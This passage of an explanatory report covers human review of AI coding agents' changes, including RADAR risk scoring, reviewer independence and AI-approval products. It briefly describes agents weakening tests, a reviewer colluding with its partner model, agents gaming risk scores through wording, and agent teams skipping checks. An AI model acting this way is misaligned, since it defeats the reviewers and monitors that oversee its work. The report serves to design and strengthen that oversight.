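Two small software projects ran into milder versions of this problem. In SecurityV0's *GitHub Bot Identity* (2026), one agent reviewed pull requests that another had written, but both used the same account, so the account appeared to be reviewing its own work. The project considered registering a separate GitHub App for each agent, which would give each one its own name and permissions, and access tokens that expire after an hour. In Raxx's *ADR 0096 — Per-PR Context Swap*, agents opened pull requests under their operator's account, so GitHub would not let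 the operator approve them. The workaround was to merge with administrator rights, which skipped the check.

When an agent has its own account, the person who gave it the task looks like an independent reviewer, so GitHub bars that person from approving Copilot's pull request. GitLab's *Composite Identity* instructs GitLab's developers always to record the human as the author of the merge request, so that the usual ban on approving one's own work applies. Neither protection necessarily covers an agent account that a company builds for itself on GitHub. Requiring two human approvals would ensure that at least one came from someone who had not requested the change.

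The account should also have only the access its work requires (the principle of least privilege). A coding agent needs to read the repository, write to its own branches and open pull requests. It doesn't need to belong to any team whose approval counts, hold administrator rights, dismiss reviews or appear on a bypass list. On GitLab, an agent acting for someone can access only what both it and that person are allowed to access (GitLab, 2025). GitLab's *Composite identity* describes scheduled automations as an exception because they run with no human user. Their own permissions should therefore be especially narrow.

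### Example: a small payments repository

Suppose the online shop keeps its payments code in one repository. The four developers on the payments team and the three engineers on the platform team, which runs the servers and deployments, all have write access. Nobody belongs to both teams, so one approval cannot count for both. The shop uses the required reviewer rule as follows.

| Path | What it holds | Approvals needed |
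|---|---|---|
| `.github/` | CODEOWNERS, build and deployment workflows | 2 platform |
| `AGENTS.md`, `.mcp.json` | Agent instructions and tool connections | 1 platform |
| `infra/` | Servers, networks, access to secrets | 2 platform |
| `migrations/` | Changes to the database's structure | 1 payments, 1 platform |
| `src/payments/` | Charges and refunds | 2 payments |
| `src/access/` | Login and permissions | 1 payments, 1 platform |
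| `src/audit/` | Record of who did what | 1 platform |
| Everything else | Help pages, reports, shared tools | 1 from anyone with write access |

The ruleset also requires passing tests, cancels outdated approvals and lets only the head of the platform team dismiss reviews. Its bypass list contains a single emergency account. A payments developer now asks Copilot for three changes.

The first corrects a spelling mistake in `docs/refunds.md`, which is not protected. The developer can't approve the change because they requested it, so a colleague reads the one-word diff, approves it and merges it. The shop could also let GitHub's AI reviewer approve changes like this, because GitHub lets administrators choose the paths where the AI reviewer's approval counts.

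The second is the fix for voucher refunds. Copilot rewrites a help page, corrects the calculation in `src/payments/` and adds a migration so that the database records each voucher's value. The developer marks the draft as ready, and GitHub asks the owners for reviews. The harmless help page has to wait too, because it is in the same pull request as the protected files. The change needs one platform approval and two payments approvals, and the payments approvals must come from the three developers who did not request the change.

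One payments developer and one platform engineer approve. A second payments developer then notices that the calculation is wrong when a customer returns only one of two items. Copilot pushes a correction, which cancels both approvals, and the platform engineer has to approve again even though the migration hasn't changed. GitLab avoids this problem in its own repository by cancelling only the approvals of owners whose files changed. The shop could have avoided it by asking for the migration in a separate pull request.

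The third request is to make deployments faster. Copilot edits `.github/workflows/deploy.yml` so that the tests no longer run before a new version goes live. The edit does what the developer asked, and the tests on the pull request pass because the payments code hasn't changed. But two platform engineers must approve the edit, and the first to review it notices the missing step and requests changes. Copilot restores the tests and saves time by reusing downloaded components instead. Both engineers approve the revised change, and it merges.

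The rules govern merging, but not what happens on the agent's branch beforehand, where a workflow can run with access to secrets. GitHub pauses Copilot's workflows by default, but this gives only partial protection because any of the shop's seven engineers could end the pause before the platform team had read the file. GitHub's *Optionally skip approval for Copilot coding agent Actions workflows* (2026) describes a setting that removes the pause altogether. The shop should leave the pause on and keep its payment keys out of reach of workflows on unmerged branches, for example by putting the keys behind a separate approval step at deployment.

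### Common faults

Most of the faults below go unnoticed in daily work, because changes still merge and the settings page still shows review as required.

| Fault | Sign | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| A protected file has no owner | GitHub shows no owner's name when someone opens the file | Add a line for it, below the general line |
| A general line overrides a specific one | Requests for security files go to the general team | Move the general line to the top |
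| One approval satisfies several owners | A file with two owning teams merges after one approves | Add a required reviewer entry for each team |
| Owners have left | CODEOWNERS names people without access, or requests go unanswered | Name teams, and update them when people leave |
| Administrators are exempt | Protected changes merge without the required approvals | Take administrators off the bypass list |
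| An old exception remains | Nobody can explain an entry on the bypass list | Remove it and see what stops working |
| An agent uses a person's account | One person seems to open more changes than anyone could write | Give the agent its own account |
| A path rule misses a risky change | An incident begins in a file that is not on the list | Add the file, or move the risky code |

When a code owner leaves, protection can weaken even though no one has changed a rule. GitHub skips any CODEOWNERS line with invalid syntax, and assigns no owner if the named person or team doesn't exist or lacks access. According to a copy of GitLab's help text, an entry with no reachable owner may count as approved automatically, although branches that require owner approval still honour such entries. When someone opens the CODEOWNERS file, GitHub lists the errors it finds, so a monthly check takes only a few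 minutes.

Administrators who are taken off the bypass list can still edit their repository's rulesets. A company can set its most important rules for the whole organisation, so that the administrator of a single repository cannot change them, and watch the audit log for bypasses. GitHub's log records whether an agent was responsible for an action, so the company can easily set an alert for when an agent bypasses a rule.

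The hardest fault to repair is a path rule that misses a risky change. In the payments repository, the refund calculation might use a rounding function in `src/common/numbers.py`, which is not protected because most of the file serves stock reports. If Copilot changes the rounding to tidy up a report, one colleague can approve it, and every refund may then be a penny out. The shop can move the function into `src/payments/` once it knows about the problem. It could also find and protect every file that the payments code relies on, but that would send many harmless changes to the payments team. For shared files like this one, the shop needs a way to judge what a change does, whichever directory it is in.

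## Scoring the risk of each change: Meta's system

Meta uses a system called RADAR (Risk Aware Diff Auto Review) to judge the risk of each code change, including edits to shared files. RADAR merges the changes that pass its checks and sends the rest to human reviewers.

Few organisations go this far. *Collaborator or Assistant?* (2026) followed coding agents' pull requests from opening to merging and found that automation had authorised only 54 merges, or 0.07%. Anthropic's Claude Code team also sorts changes by risk, into three tiers, but Meta has published more about how its sorting works.

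### Who or what wrote the change

RADAR first identifies the source of a change, which may be a person, a fixed script, an AI-written bulk edit, or a runbook. A fixed script makes the same mechanical edit in many files. In an AI-written bulk edit, a language model writes each edit, and the results vary. A runbook is a set of prepared instructions that Meta's coding agent RACER follows for one kind of job, such as deleting unused code. When Adams and colleagues studied RACER, it was merging about 3,000 changes a week, 59% of them without human revisions.

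The source determines which checks apply. In the table, P20 means that only the 20% of changes with the lowest risk scores qualify.

| Source | What Meta vets in advance | Usual score threshold | Does an AI review each change? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed script | The script | None | No |
| AI-written bulk edit | The edit's configuration | P20 | Yes |
| AI runbook | Its record over 60 days | P20, or P50 if Meta has put it on a trusted list | Yes |
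| Person | Role, experience and on-call cover | P5 | Yes |

People face the strictest threshold because an engineer might change anything, whereas a runbook repeats one narrow job, so Meta can judge it on its record. Each organisation within Meta can set its own thresholds. One has relaxed its threshold for automated changes so far that the score filters out few of them, and it relies on the AI reviewer instead.

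A runbook can merge its own changes only if it has a minimum number of merged changes, has low rates of reverts and human rejections, and has caused no incidents in the past 60 days. Two runbooks that make identical edits can therefore be treated differently if people have reverted earlier changes from one of them.

A runbook's clean record is weak evidence of safety unless it covers many changes, because incidents are rare. Liu, Jabre and colleagues (2026) report in *A Preliminary Study on Explaining Risk of Code Changes using LLM-Based Prediction Models* that about two changes in a thousand at Meta cause an outage. At that rate, a runbook of average risk has a 67% chance of making 200 changes without an incident. It would take about 1,500 changes without an incident to show, with 95% confidence, that a runbook is safer than average. Adams and colleagues don't say what minimum number of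 changes Meta requires.

Meta also caps how many changes each runbook can make in a day, from 10 for a runbook that is starting cautiously to 2,000 for one with an established record. The cap limits the damage if a runbook goes wrong, but a runbook capped at 2,000 could still merge 6,000 more changes if engineers took three days to trace an incident to it. A denylist permanently bars particular runbooks that have caused incidents or that work on sensitive areas.

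### Changes that always go to a person

Some changes need a human reviewer, however safe they look. RADAR excludes code that is open source, falls under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act (a US law on companies' financial reporting) or requires additional reviews. For changes by people, it also excludes those that are unfinished, have already been rejected by a reviewer, contain certain phrases or touch certain files.

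These exclusions serve the same purpose as the shop's list of protected files. The shop would still need its list if it adopted a risk score, since an edit to `src/payments/` should go to the payments team even when the score is low.

### How the score works

The Diff Risk Score estimates how likely a change is to cause an incident. Meta first used it to relax code freezes, which are periods, such as holiday shopping weeks, when teams stop releasing code to avoid outages. Meta (2025) reports that during one partner event in 2024, the score let engineers merge more than 10,000 changes that a freeze would have blocked, with minimal effect on live services.

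*Moving Faster and Reducing Risk* (Abreu, Murali and colleagues, 2024) describes how the score developed. The early version was a statistical formula that combined about a dozen measures, such as how many files a change touched and how well the author knew them. It couldn't read the code, so it might flag a change that only added comments to a file with a bad history. The team then trained language models on past changes, each labelled by whether it had caused a severe incident. Each model reads the title, the test plan and the code, and answers 0 for safe or 1 for risky. The score comes from the probability it assigns to 1.

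Adams and colleagues illustrate the score's performance with a setting that flags 10% of changes and catches 60% of those that cause incidents. Suppose Meta scores 10,000 changes, of which 20 are bad:

| | Changes | Bad changes | Share that are bad |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 1,000 | 12 | 1.2% |
| Not flagged | 9,000 | 8 | 0.09% |

A flagged change is 13.5 times as likely to cause an incident as an unflagged one. But 988 of the 1,000 flagged changes are harmless, so an engineer who believes a warning is a false alarm will nearly always be right. The system also fails to flag 40% of the changes that cause incidents.

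The 60% may be too high. When Abreu and colleagues tested their models on past changes, holding back the riskiest 10% would have caught 27.9% of severe incidents with the formula and about 42% with the best language model. Liu and colleagues still cite a figure of over 40%. At 40%, the flagged group would hold 8 of the 20 bad changes, and a flagged change would be only 6 times as likely to be bad as an unflagged one.

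RADAR depends on the low end of the risk scale to identify changes that nobody needs to read. In the 2024 tests, the half of changes that the best model scored as riskier contained about 89% of severe incidents, which leaves 11% in the safer half, or about two of the 20 bad changes in the example. Reviewing the 5,000 changes in the safer half at $20 each would cost $100,000, and a reviewer who caught half of serious faults would prevent about one incident. The reviews would pay for themselves if that incident cost more than $100,000. *Learning from Change* (Kapel, Lennartz and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that an infrastructure failure can cost that much in an hour. The score alone is therefore a weak basis for letting half of all changes skip review, and Meta's other checks have to remove much of the remaining risk.

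Another weakness of percentile thresholds is that they fix the share of changes that qualify, whatever the actual risk. P50 always admits the safest half. If agents began to write riskier code across the company and Meta recalculated the percentiles, that half would be riskier than before, and RADAR would still accept it even though no one had changed a setting.

Authors may also be able to influence the score through their wording. On its review page, Meta advises the author of a high-scoring change to write a fuller test plan, which the model then reads. This may lead to better testing, but a few more sentences might also lower the score without making the code safer, and an agent can easily write them.

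### The AI reviewer and the final steps

Changes with low enough scores go to an AI reviewer, which compares each edit with lists of safe and risky signs. The safe signs include deleted dead code, formatting, documentation, extra logging and refactoring, which reorganises code without altering what it does. The risky signs include logic errors, slower performance, large structural changes and security faults such as exposed passwords. If the reviewer finds any risky sign, the change goes to a person. RADAR accepts a change only if every edit falls into a safe category and the reviewer's confidence is at least 8 out of 10.

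The confidence figure is the model's rating of its own judgement. Adams and colleagues don't report how often changes rated 8 turn out to be safe, so a rating of 8 doesn't necessarily mean an 80% probability that the change is safe.

Meta's treatment of tests may also leave a gap. The reviewer treats test updates as a safe pattern, even though agents sometimes weaken tests. Meta's bar on runbooks with "test" in their names wouldn't stop another runbook from editing a test as part of a different change. It would be safer if RADAR accepted new tests but sent edits to existing tests to a person.

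If an automated change passes the AI reviewer and the remaining automated checks, it merges after the delay for objections. If it fails at any stage, it goes to human review.

For changes written by people, RADAR works in two steps. The first, verification, checks whether the author can use deferred review. To qualify, the author must have a suitable role or have made more than 10 changes in the past year, and must be part of an on-call rota. Interns must have worked at Meta for at least 60 days. The second step, approval, uses stricter criteria to determine whether to drop the later review as well. The author can always choose to wait for a human reviewer instead.

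About 26% of changes pass verification. That is surprisingly high if only the safest 5% qualify, so either many organisations have relaxed the default or Meta excludes changes that failed earlier checks from the rate.

### What Meta's results show

By the time of the study, RADAR had reviewed 535,290 changes and merged 331,720 of them, and it was reviewing up to 25,000 a day. After Meta relaxed a score threshold from P25 to P50, the approval rate reached 60.31%. The changes RADAR reviewed were reverted a third as often as other changes and caused incidents a fiftieth as often. If other changes cause outages at the usual rate of two in a thousand, the 535,290 changes caused about 21 incidents, compared with about 1,070 at the usual rate.

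This is strong evidence that a company can merge hundreds of thousands of selected changes automatically without a large rise in incidents. It doesn't show that automatic review works as well as human review, because RADAR selects changes that were already unlikely to cause trouble. The figures from Abreu and colleagues give a rough idea of how much this selection matters. If 89% of severe incidents come from the riskier half of changes, the safer half has about an eighth of the riskier half's incident rate before any review. RADAR's exclusions and its list of safe edits must widen the gap. The AI reviewer may also prevent some incidents by catching faults, but the published results can't separate that effect from the effect of selection.

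Meta's counting method also makes the comparison hard to interpret. Meta divides reverts and incidents by the number of changes RADAR reviewed, although RADAR merged only 62% of them. If Meta counted only failures among the changes RADAR merged, the revert rate per merged change would be about half that of other changes, and the incident rate about 1/31. If it also counted failures among the changes RADAR passed to people, the figures reflect both automatic and human review.

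The results for the threshold are weaker still. Adams and colleagues conclude that moving from P25 to P50 let more changes through without making the code less safe. But they don't give the approval rate before the move, or separate revert and incident rates before and after it. They also acknowledge that Meta may have changed its models and rules during the same period.

Meta reports that the median time from publishing a change to closing it was "over 330%" lower with RADAR, which is impossible because a time can't fall by more than 100%. Perhaps human-reviewed changes took 330% longer, in which case the reduction was about 77%. The median time that changes spent waiting for and undergoing review was 35% lower. Both figures compare changes that RADAR handled with changes that people reviewed, and simple changes would probably close faster under either system.

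A fairer test would take changes that RADAR had cleared, send a random half to human reviewers as well, and compare the outcomes. But incidents are so rare among these changes that the test would need more than half a million changes in each group to reliably detect even a doubling of the incident rate. Reverts are more common, so a test that compared revert rates could finish sooner.

### Extra review for the riskiest changes

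In a randomised trial at Meta, described in *Code Reviewer Recommendation for High Risk Diffs at Scale*, Paraspatki, Reznicek and colleagues took 15,794 changes from the riskiest 5% and assigned about half to a stricter process. Each of these changes got an additional reviewer with relevant experience. If a change's author tried to merge it without that reviewer's approval or another accepted way of reducing the risk, a warning appeared, which the author could dismiss by giving a reason.

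Authors in the stricter group abandoned 13% more changes, and reviewers wrote 6% more comments. The share of changes whose final version fell below the high-risk threshold rose by 9.56%, while the time from publishing to merging grew by only 0.45%. Since Meta assigned the changes at random, the process very likely caused these differences. The trial shows that a warning and a second reviewer make people take more care while adding little time, but it didn't measure incidents, and a lower score could come from a better description as well as from better code.

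Liu and colleagues also highlighted the parts of each change that most influenced the model, to show reviewers of flagged changes where to look. In changes that had caused outages, the top two highlighted blocks made up about a quarter of the changed lines and included a faulty line 54% of the time. A reviewer who read only those blocks would have less to read but would miss the fault in nearly half of cases. Of the 55 responses collected from engineers, 48 were negative. Some engineers complained that the tool highlighted test files and routine code.

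### Scores at other companies

A company without Meta's resources could ask a general-purpose language model how risky each change is, but a statistical model may raise fewer false alarms. *Deployment Risk Assessment Using Diff-Aware Features* (Kurup, Suh and colleagues, 2026) compared the two approaches at Amazon Prime Video, where about 5% of changes cause an incident. The language model was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025, and the statistical model used 28 measurements of each change. In a batch of 1,000 changes, 50 of them bad, each method would catch about 39 of the bad ones, but the statistical model would flag about 43 changes in total and Claude about 250.

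Abreu and colleagues saw a similar pattern at Meta. Before they trained their language models on past incidents, the models caught fewer severe incidents than the simple formula did. Newer language models may well do better, but a company that wants a useful score should probably start by recording which of its changes caused incidents.

The Prime Video team had tested its model on past changes but not yet on live releases. The model's precision (the share of flagged changes that are actually bad) was 93%, but precision depends on how common bad changes are. If the model made errors at the same rates at Meta, where two changes in a thousand cause outages, about a third of its flags would be correct.

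Kurup and colleagues also found that the size of a change is a poor predictor of its risk. A model that used only measures of complexity, such as how deeply the code nests conditions, did much better than one that used only measures of size. Removing the size measures from the full model made no real difference. This is a reason to doubt rules that let small changes skip review, such as the limits on files and lines that *Collaborator or Assistant?* suggests. Under such a rule, a one-line edit that caused the shop's rounding error could go unreviewed.

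Banks use scores more cautiously. At the Dutch bank ING, a person still approves every change, and the score only helps teams decide which ones to examine closely. Kapel and colleagues studied 175,000 changes at the bank, about 2.4% of which had caused incidents. Models trained on the bank's records predicted incidents better than its existing rules did, especially when they included information about each team's past performance. The researchers avoided large language models because regulators and engineers need to see why a change got its score.

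Smaller teams can use *DRS-OSS* (2025), an open-source scoring tool that runs on a single graphics card with 20 GB of memory. It can send risky changes to particular reviewers or choose which tests to run, and teams can retrain it on their own code.

### When a risky change gets a low score

Kamalı and colleagues warn that a system that routes changes by risk may classify a dangerous change as safe, so the change skips the review it most needed. This is worse than an ordinary missed fault because the low score also means that people who might have noticed the danger don't review the change.

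*SENTRY* (Arulpragasam, Henrysson and colleagues, 2026) shows that a model can improve on an earlier method and still rate many harmful changes as low risk. At the Royal Bank of Canada, people who request a change fill in a questionnaire about its risks, and some learn which answers produce a low rating. The questionnaire identified about 20% of the changes that went on to cause major incidents. In a test, the new model identified 22 of 35 such changes (63%) but rated the other 13 as low risk.

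A stricter threshold would catch more of them but also raise more false alarms, and there are already many. The model wrongly flagged 11% of the harmless changes in the test. At a bank that makes 200,000 changes a year, that would be more than 20,000 false alarms. The Royal Bank of Canada's records contain only about 33 major incidents a year, of which the model might catch 21. The real false-alarm rate may be lower, because the "harmless" changes in the test included some that had caused minor incidents. Still, a score like this is better suited to directing reviewers' attention than to deciding which changes can skip review.

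An early mistake can also mislead later checks. Kamalı and colleagues give the example of an AI tool that describes a change to access permissions as a routine adjustment. A second tool relies on that description and chooses a general programmer instead of a security expert to review the change. RADAR's layers could similarly fail together if the score and the AI reviewer both relied on the author's description. For example, the AI reviewer might accept Copilot's rounding edit as refactoring because Copilot had described it that way.

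Kamalı and colleagues propose adding a stage that reviews the routing decisions and continuously monitoring how the system classifies changes. They don't specify how the stage would work. One inexpensive version would give a second model the code without the author's description, ask it what the change does, and send the change to a person if the answer doesn't match the category that let the change through. For the rounding edit, the second model would only need to notice that some results now differ. People could also check a sample of the cleared changes.

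Risk scoring doesn't help with changes that never get a score. Meta says that code changes are the largest source of its incidents, and that changes to configuration (the settings that control how running software behaves) are another large source. It has begun to build models that score configuration changes too, though in 2025 they were less developed than the ones for code. Until a company can score its configuration changes, it should use the same tests it would apply to any other output to decide which ones need approval, starting with whether anyone can undo the change.

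## Choosing a reviewer that is independent, and when it may be an AI

A reviewer that repeats the author's mistakes adds little, so an organisation needs a way to tell how independent a candidate is. The most convenient reviewer is usually a new session of the model that wrote the change, which is available at any hour and reads quickly but may repeat that model's mistakes.

### The parts of independence

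Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, asks whether an AI reviewer has seen the conversation that produced the work, has reviewed the same work before, ranks below the author in a team of agents, and is a different model from the author. An organisation also has to know who wrote the work, what the reviewer can consult, and whose judgement prevails if the author and reviewer disagree. The table lists six checks based on these concerns and applies them to a new session of the model that wrote the work.

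| Part | What to check | Does a new session of the same model have it? |
|---|---|---|
| Different author | The reviewer wrote none of the change | On paper only, since the same model wrote it |
| Fresh context | The reviewer has not seen the author's conversation or reasoning | Yes |
| Different information | The reviewer can consult something the author did not use, such as records of past incidents | Only if somebody supplies it |
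| Different model | The reviewer runs on another model, preferably from another developer | No |
| No stake in the result | The reviewer's task does not depend on the change merging | Only if its instructions are separate from the author's |
| Authority | The author cannot merge over the reviewer's objection | Only if the platform's settings enforce it |

The organisation can supply the information, the separate instructions and the authority, but the reviewer will still be the model that made the mistake.

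An agent's instructions can give it a stake in getting a change merged, even though software earns nothing from a merge. Help Net Security's *Claude Ship gives AI a seat on both sides of code review* (2026) describes `/ship`, a Claude Code command that has Claude open a pull request, review it and deal with the feedback and failing tests. An agent whose job is to get a change through can finish sooner by finding nothing wrong. It is safer to give the review to a separate agent whose only instruction is to look for faults.

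A reviewer who reads only the shop's refund code can spot a calculation that crashes, but needs the refund policy to know how a voucher should affect the refund. It seems best to give the reviewer the original request and the policy first, and to share the author's account only after the reviewer has formed a view, because that account could be misleading.

### What a fresh session and a different model add

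In Song's experiment, Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 30 pieces of work (code, tutorials and presentation scripts), each with five planted errors. Opus, GPT-5.4 and two Gemini models then reviewed them in 900 sessions. Song scored each review by F1, which combines the share of planted errors the reviewer found with the share of its findings that were correct.

Reviewing in a fresh context made little difference. Opus scored 27.1% when it reviewed its work in the same conversation and 28.6% in a new session, a gap small enough to be chance. The new session also didn't include the original request, which may have hidden some of the benefit.

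Changing the model looked more promising. Two fresh reviews by Opus found 42.7% of the planted errors between them, while one review by Opus and one by another developer's model found 56.7%, which still left 43% undetected. But two reviews by GPT-5.4 did about as well as the mixed pair, so the gain may have come more from GPT-5.4's skill as a reviewer than from its difference from Opus. The small, cheap Gemini 2.5 Flash scored no higher than Opus on Opus's own work. A different model is therefore worth using only if it is also a good reviewer.

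This is a small study by one person, and the records of the same-model reviews are incomplete. It is still one of the few experiments that compare a fresh session with a different model on the same work.

### The arithmetic of shared errors

Suppose two reviewers each miss 20% of serious faults. If their misses are unrelated, both will miss 20% of 20%, or 4%. If they tend to miss the same faults, the share that both miss is

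m² + ρ × m × (1 − m)

Here m is the miss rate and ρ is the correlation between the two reviewers' misses, which is 0 when the misses are unrelated and 1 when they are identical. With a correlation of 0.5, 12% of faults (0.04 + 0.5 × 0.16) get past both reviewers. The table shows what the second reviewer adds when the first misses 200 faults in every 1,000.

| Correlation | Both miss | Extra faults the second reviewer catches, per 1,000 |
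|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4% | 160 |
| 0.2 | 7.2% | 128 |
| 0.5 | 12% | 80 |
| 0.77 | 16.3% | 37 |

*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared how GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini forecast 568 events. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.77, although three different companies built the models. The usual range for human forecasters is 0.1 to 0.3, according to the paper.

The figure of 0.77 is probably higher than it would be for code review, because every sensible forecaster is wrong in the same direction when an unlikely event happens. The range for people also comes from an older study that used different questions. The figure is not a sound estimate for code, but it is a good reason not to assume 0.

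Better models do not solve the problem. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that errors were more alike among accurate models, and among models that shared a developer or a base architecture. According to Song, that research covered more than 350 models, and when two models were both wrong on one set of tests, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. Song's own experiment suggests that changing the model helps somewhat. Two Opus sessions both found 52.2% of the errors that at least one of them found, compared with 37% to 46% for pairs of different models.

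A reviewer's skill can matter more than its independence. Suppose an AI reviewer misses 20% of faults, and the second reviewer is a person who misses 70%, independently of the AI. Together they miss 14%, which is worse than the 12% missed by two such AI reviewers whose misses have a correlation of 0.5. The person would have to catch more than 40% of faults to be the better choice.

### Whether models favour their own work

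A model that preferred its own code would be a poor judge of it even if it could see the faults. Several early studies reported such a preference, but *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) points out that they did not separate bias from quality. A strong model that always prefers its own answers to a much weaker model's may do so because its answers are better.

The newest work on code finds little sign that models recognise programs they wrote. In *Style, Not Self*, Barkhordar and Thapa (2026) showed five models short programs and asked each whether it had written them. After correction for how readily each model claimed authorship, the models were right between 49% and 58% of the time, against 50% for guessing. When asked to pick their own program from a pair, most models picked the longer one. Claude Haiku 4.5 rated its own programs higher in a blind comparison, but the preference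 disappeared when the researchers removed comments, type labels and local names.

The name on a piece of work also seems to have little effect on how a model scores it. In *Structured but Fragile* (2026), four models scored plans for defending computer networks, some of which were falsely labeled with the name of the model scoring them. Over 108 comparisons, the label changed the average score by 0.0.

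Shared mistakes therefore look like a bigger problem than a model's preference for its own code. The preference for long, well-documented code is a separate weakness, though, because an agent can add documentation to bad code with almost no effort. A team could run one of its AI reviews on a copy of the change without comments and check whether the verdict stays the same. The findings above also come from models that nobody had trained to recognise their own output. Barkhordar and Thapa cite an experiment in which a reviewer trained to recognise its partner's code could still collude with that partner after the comments were removed.

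### When each agent leaves the checking to another

Adding agents can reduce checking. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) asked Claude models to write a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program had to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost per patient to $1,000. It could not do both, so the finished program showed which goal the agents had put first.

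One agent working alone caught more cases than a team of nine, where a manager divided the work among eight coders. The gap was 59 percentage points with Claude Mythos Preview, the most capable model in the test, about 35 with Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and 1 to 5 with two other models. On another task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap of the five models. A test of one agent therefore doesn't reliably predict how a team will behave.

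The researchers had another model read the transcripts. Teams were less likely than single agents to run the finished program on real data, to notice that it missed sick patients, and to try to fix it when they noticed. In a statistical analysis, these three behaviours accounted for 84% of the gap on the sepsis task, but much less on the news task.

Ordinary review did not reliably help, even though coders needed a reviewer's approval to finish any piece of work. The researchers tried giving each coder a dedicated reviewer, having the coders review one another and having the manager review everything. They also told reviewers to consider the safety of the whole system. Teams did best when one coder served as safety lead, responsible for the finished system and free to edit any file, and the manager wrote down the safety requirements before dividing the work. On the sepsis task, this brought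 the teams back to the level of a single agent.

All the models came from Anthropic, and the task was unusual because its two goals could not both be met. But the same thing could easily happen with the shop's voucher fix. A payments developer could approve the calculation and a platform engineer the migration, without either of them trying a refund from start to finish. One named reviewer should be responsible for that test. A safety lead who edits the code becomes one of its authors, so someone else would still have to review those edits.

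### The Claude Code team's reviewers

Claude writes about 90% of Claude Code's code and also does most of the reviewing, so the process doesn't have a different model checking the work. The team relies on several layers of checks instead. Wang says the team aims to merge most changes with at most one person involved, without increasing reverts or incidents. That person can be the author, in which case Claude is the only other reader of the change.

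Review starts before a pull request exists, when Claude runs the tests and a second agent reads the diff in a fresh context. @IT, which summarises the team's account, reports that Boris Cherny, the creator of Claude Code, thinks results are two to three times better when Claude can verify its own work.

Once the pull request is open, several agents look for bugs in parallel by comparing the change with its stated purpose and the rest of the repository. Other agents then vote on each finding, and the system posts only those with enough support. It drops remarks about style or tidiness, ranks the rest by severity and labels bugs that predate the change. Voting reduces false alarms, but it can't catch a bug that every searching agent missed, and voters that share a model may all accept the same mistake.

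A separate review looks for security faults. An open finding from either review blocks the merge until someone fixes it or closes it with a reason. This gives the reviewers real authority only if someone other than the author decides whether the reason is good enough.

A classifier, which is a model that sorts inputs into categories, then reads the change and assigns a risk tier.

| Tier | Examples | Human approvals |
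|---|---|---|
| Low | Documentation, wording, features for internal use, additions behind a switch | None, if the automated reviews pass |
| Medium | Ordinary product changes, and sensitive areas such as the automatic updater | 1 |
| High | The riskiest code, and a few cases that always need two people | 2 |

A second classifier flags changes that another person should review even though their tier doesn't require it. Changes to some paths always need a person's review, regardless of either classifier's output. The owners of each part of the code choose which low-risk changes to it may merge on automated checks alone.

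Approved changes join a queue, where the tests run again on the latest version of the code. This catches pairs of changes that work separately but fail together. New features usually reach Anthropic's employees before customers, with a switch that can turn them off without a new release.

From June to September 2026, the number of merged changes more than doubled, while the share that the team reverted fell by more than 40%. If the number had exactly doubled and the share had fallen by exactly 40%, the team would still have had 20% more reverts. These results are good evidence that a team can merge much faster without a larger share of its changes failing. They don't isolate the effect of letting an AI approve changes, because the process also included human approvals and gradual release, and the team may also have been using better models by September.

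The team also has no mechanism yet to tighten approvals automatically when reverts or incidents rise. Its engineers want one before they let more changes merge without a person's approval.

### Fifty rounds of review

One night, a change to an internal command-line tool went through more than 50 rounds of AI review and correction. When the engineers traced the code that the reviewer kept flagging, they found that about 59% of it had been there at the first review. The reviewer had been finding a few more of the old bugs each time, not just new ones introduced by the corrections.

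This gets worse when an agent writes the code. An agent tends to act on every comment, including trivial ones a person might ignore, and each correction triggers another review. The team began tracking the number of rounds alongside the share of bugs the reviewer found, and changed its rules for repeat reviews.

| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Changes that passed in one round | 65% | 78% |
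| Changes that took five rounds or more | 8.9% | 1.5% |
| Average number of reviews before passing | 2.08 | 1.32 |

These figures would improve whether the reviewer found more bugs the first time or just raised fewer objections afterwards, so the team needs its daily test of the reviewer on past faulty changes.

The episode also matters for any product that lets an AI approve a change after a single review. The reviewer could evidently find bugs that it had missed on its first reading. If it had flagged nothing in the first round, the change would have passed with those bugs in it.

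### Products in which an AI can approve

Many products still leave the decision to a person. Anthropic's Code Review, launched in March 2026, uses a group of agents to read each pull request and list suspected faults, but it doesn't approve anything. The danger is that a busy person will assume the code is sound when the list is empty and approve it without reading it.

GitHub's Copilot reviewer worked in a similar way until September 2026, when GitHub began letting administrators make its approvals count on chosen paths. Every Copilot review now assesses whether the change is ready to approve, but GitHub does not count this assessment toward the merge requirements. A company can forbid Copilot's approvals in all its repositories at once.

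Cloudflare, which runs networks for websites, built its own code review system. Cloudflare's *Orchestrating AI Code Review at scale* (2026) describes a first attempt in which engineers gave one model the diff and asked it to find bugs. The model made vague suggestions and reported syntax errors that did not exist. The current system starts up to seven specialist reviewers, each in its own session, for subjects such as security, performance and documentation. A coordinating agent then removes duplicate findings, judges how serious each one is and posts a single comment. The system approves clean code and blocks merges when it finds serious problems.

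The specialists have fresh contexts and different instructions, and Cloudflare can give each one a different model. But all their findings pass through one coordinator, so if it wrongly rates a serious fault as minor, the specialist that found the fault cannot stop the merge.

Claude Ship, Anthropic's newest product, gives teams the most freedom and even lets them remove people altogether. Mawer (2026), in *Claude Approvals*, dates its launch to 23 November 2026. It combines Code Review, Claude Approvals, and PR Steward, which corrects problems but can't approve or merge changes. *Anthropic launches Claude Ship, an AI agent that can approve code changes* (The Tech Portal, 2026) notes that with GitHub's automatic merging and a suitable policy, a change can go from pull request to merged code without human involvement.

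The policy is a file in the repository, `.claude/approvals.yml`. Each rule covers certain paths and sets whether Claude may approve changes to them and how many "seats" people must fill. Rules can depend on facts, such as the number of changed lines, or on a classifier's output, such as its estimate of how risky the change is. If several rules match a change, the strictest one applies.

Anthropic's *Claude Approvals* lists several ways in which a change can merge with no independent human review:

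- The author can fill a seat, so a rule that asks for one person may ask for nobody else.
- With no seats, a change that a bot wrote can merge unseen.
- Claude can approve a change that nothing has reviewed, unless the rule makes approval depend on a Code Review.
- If GitHub requires one approval, Claude's can be that approval.

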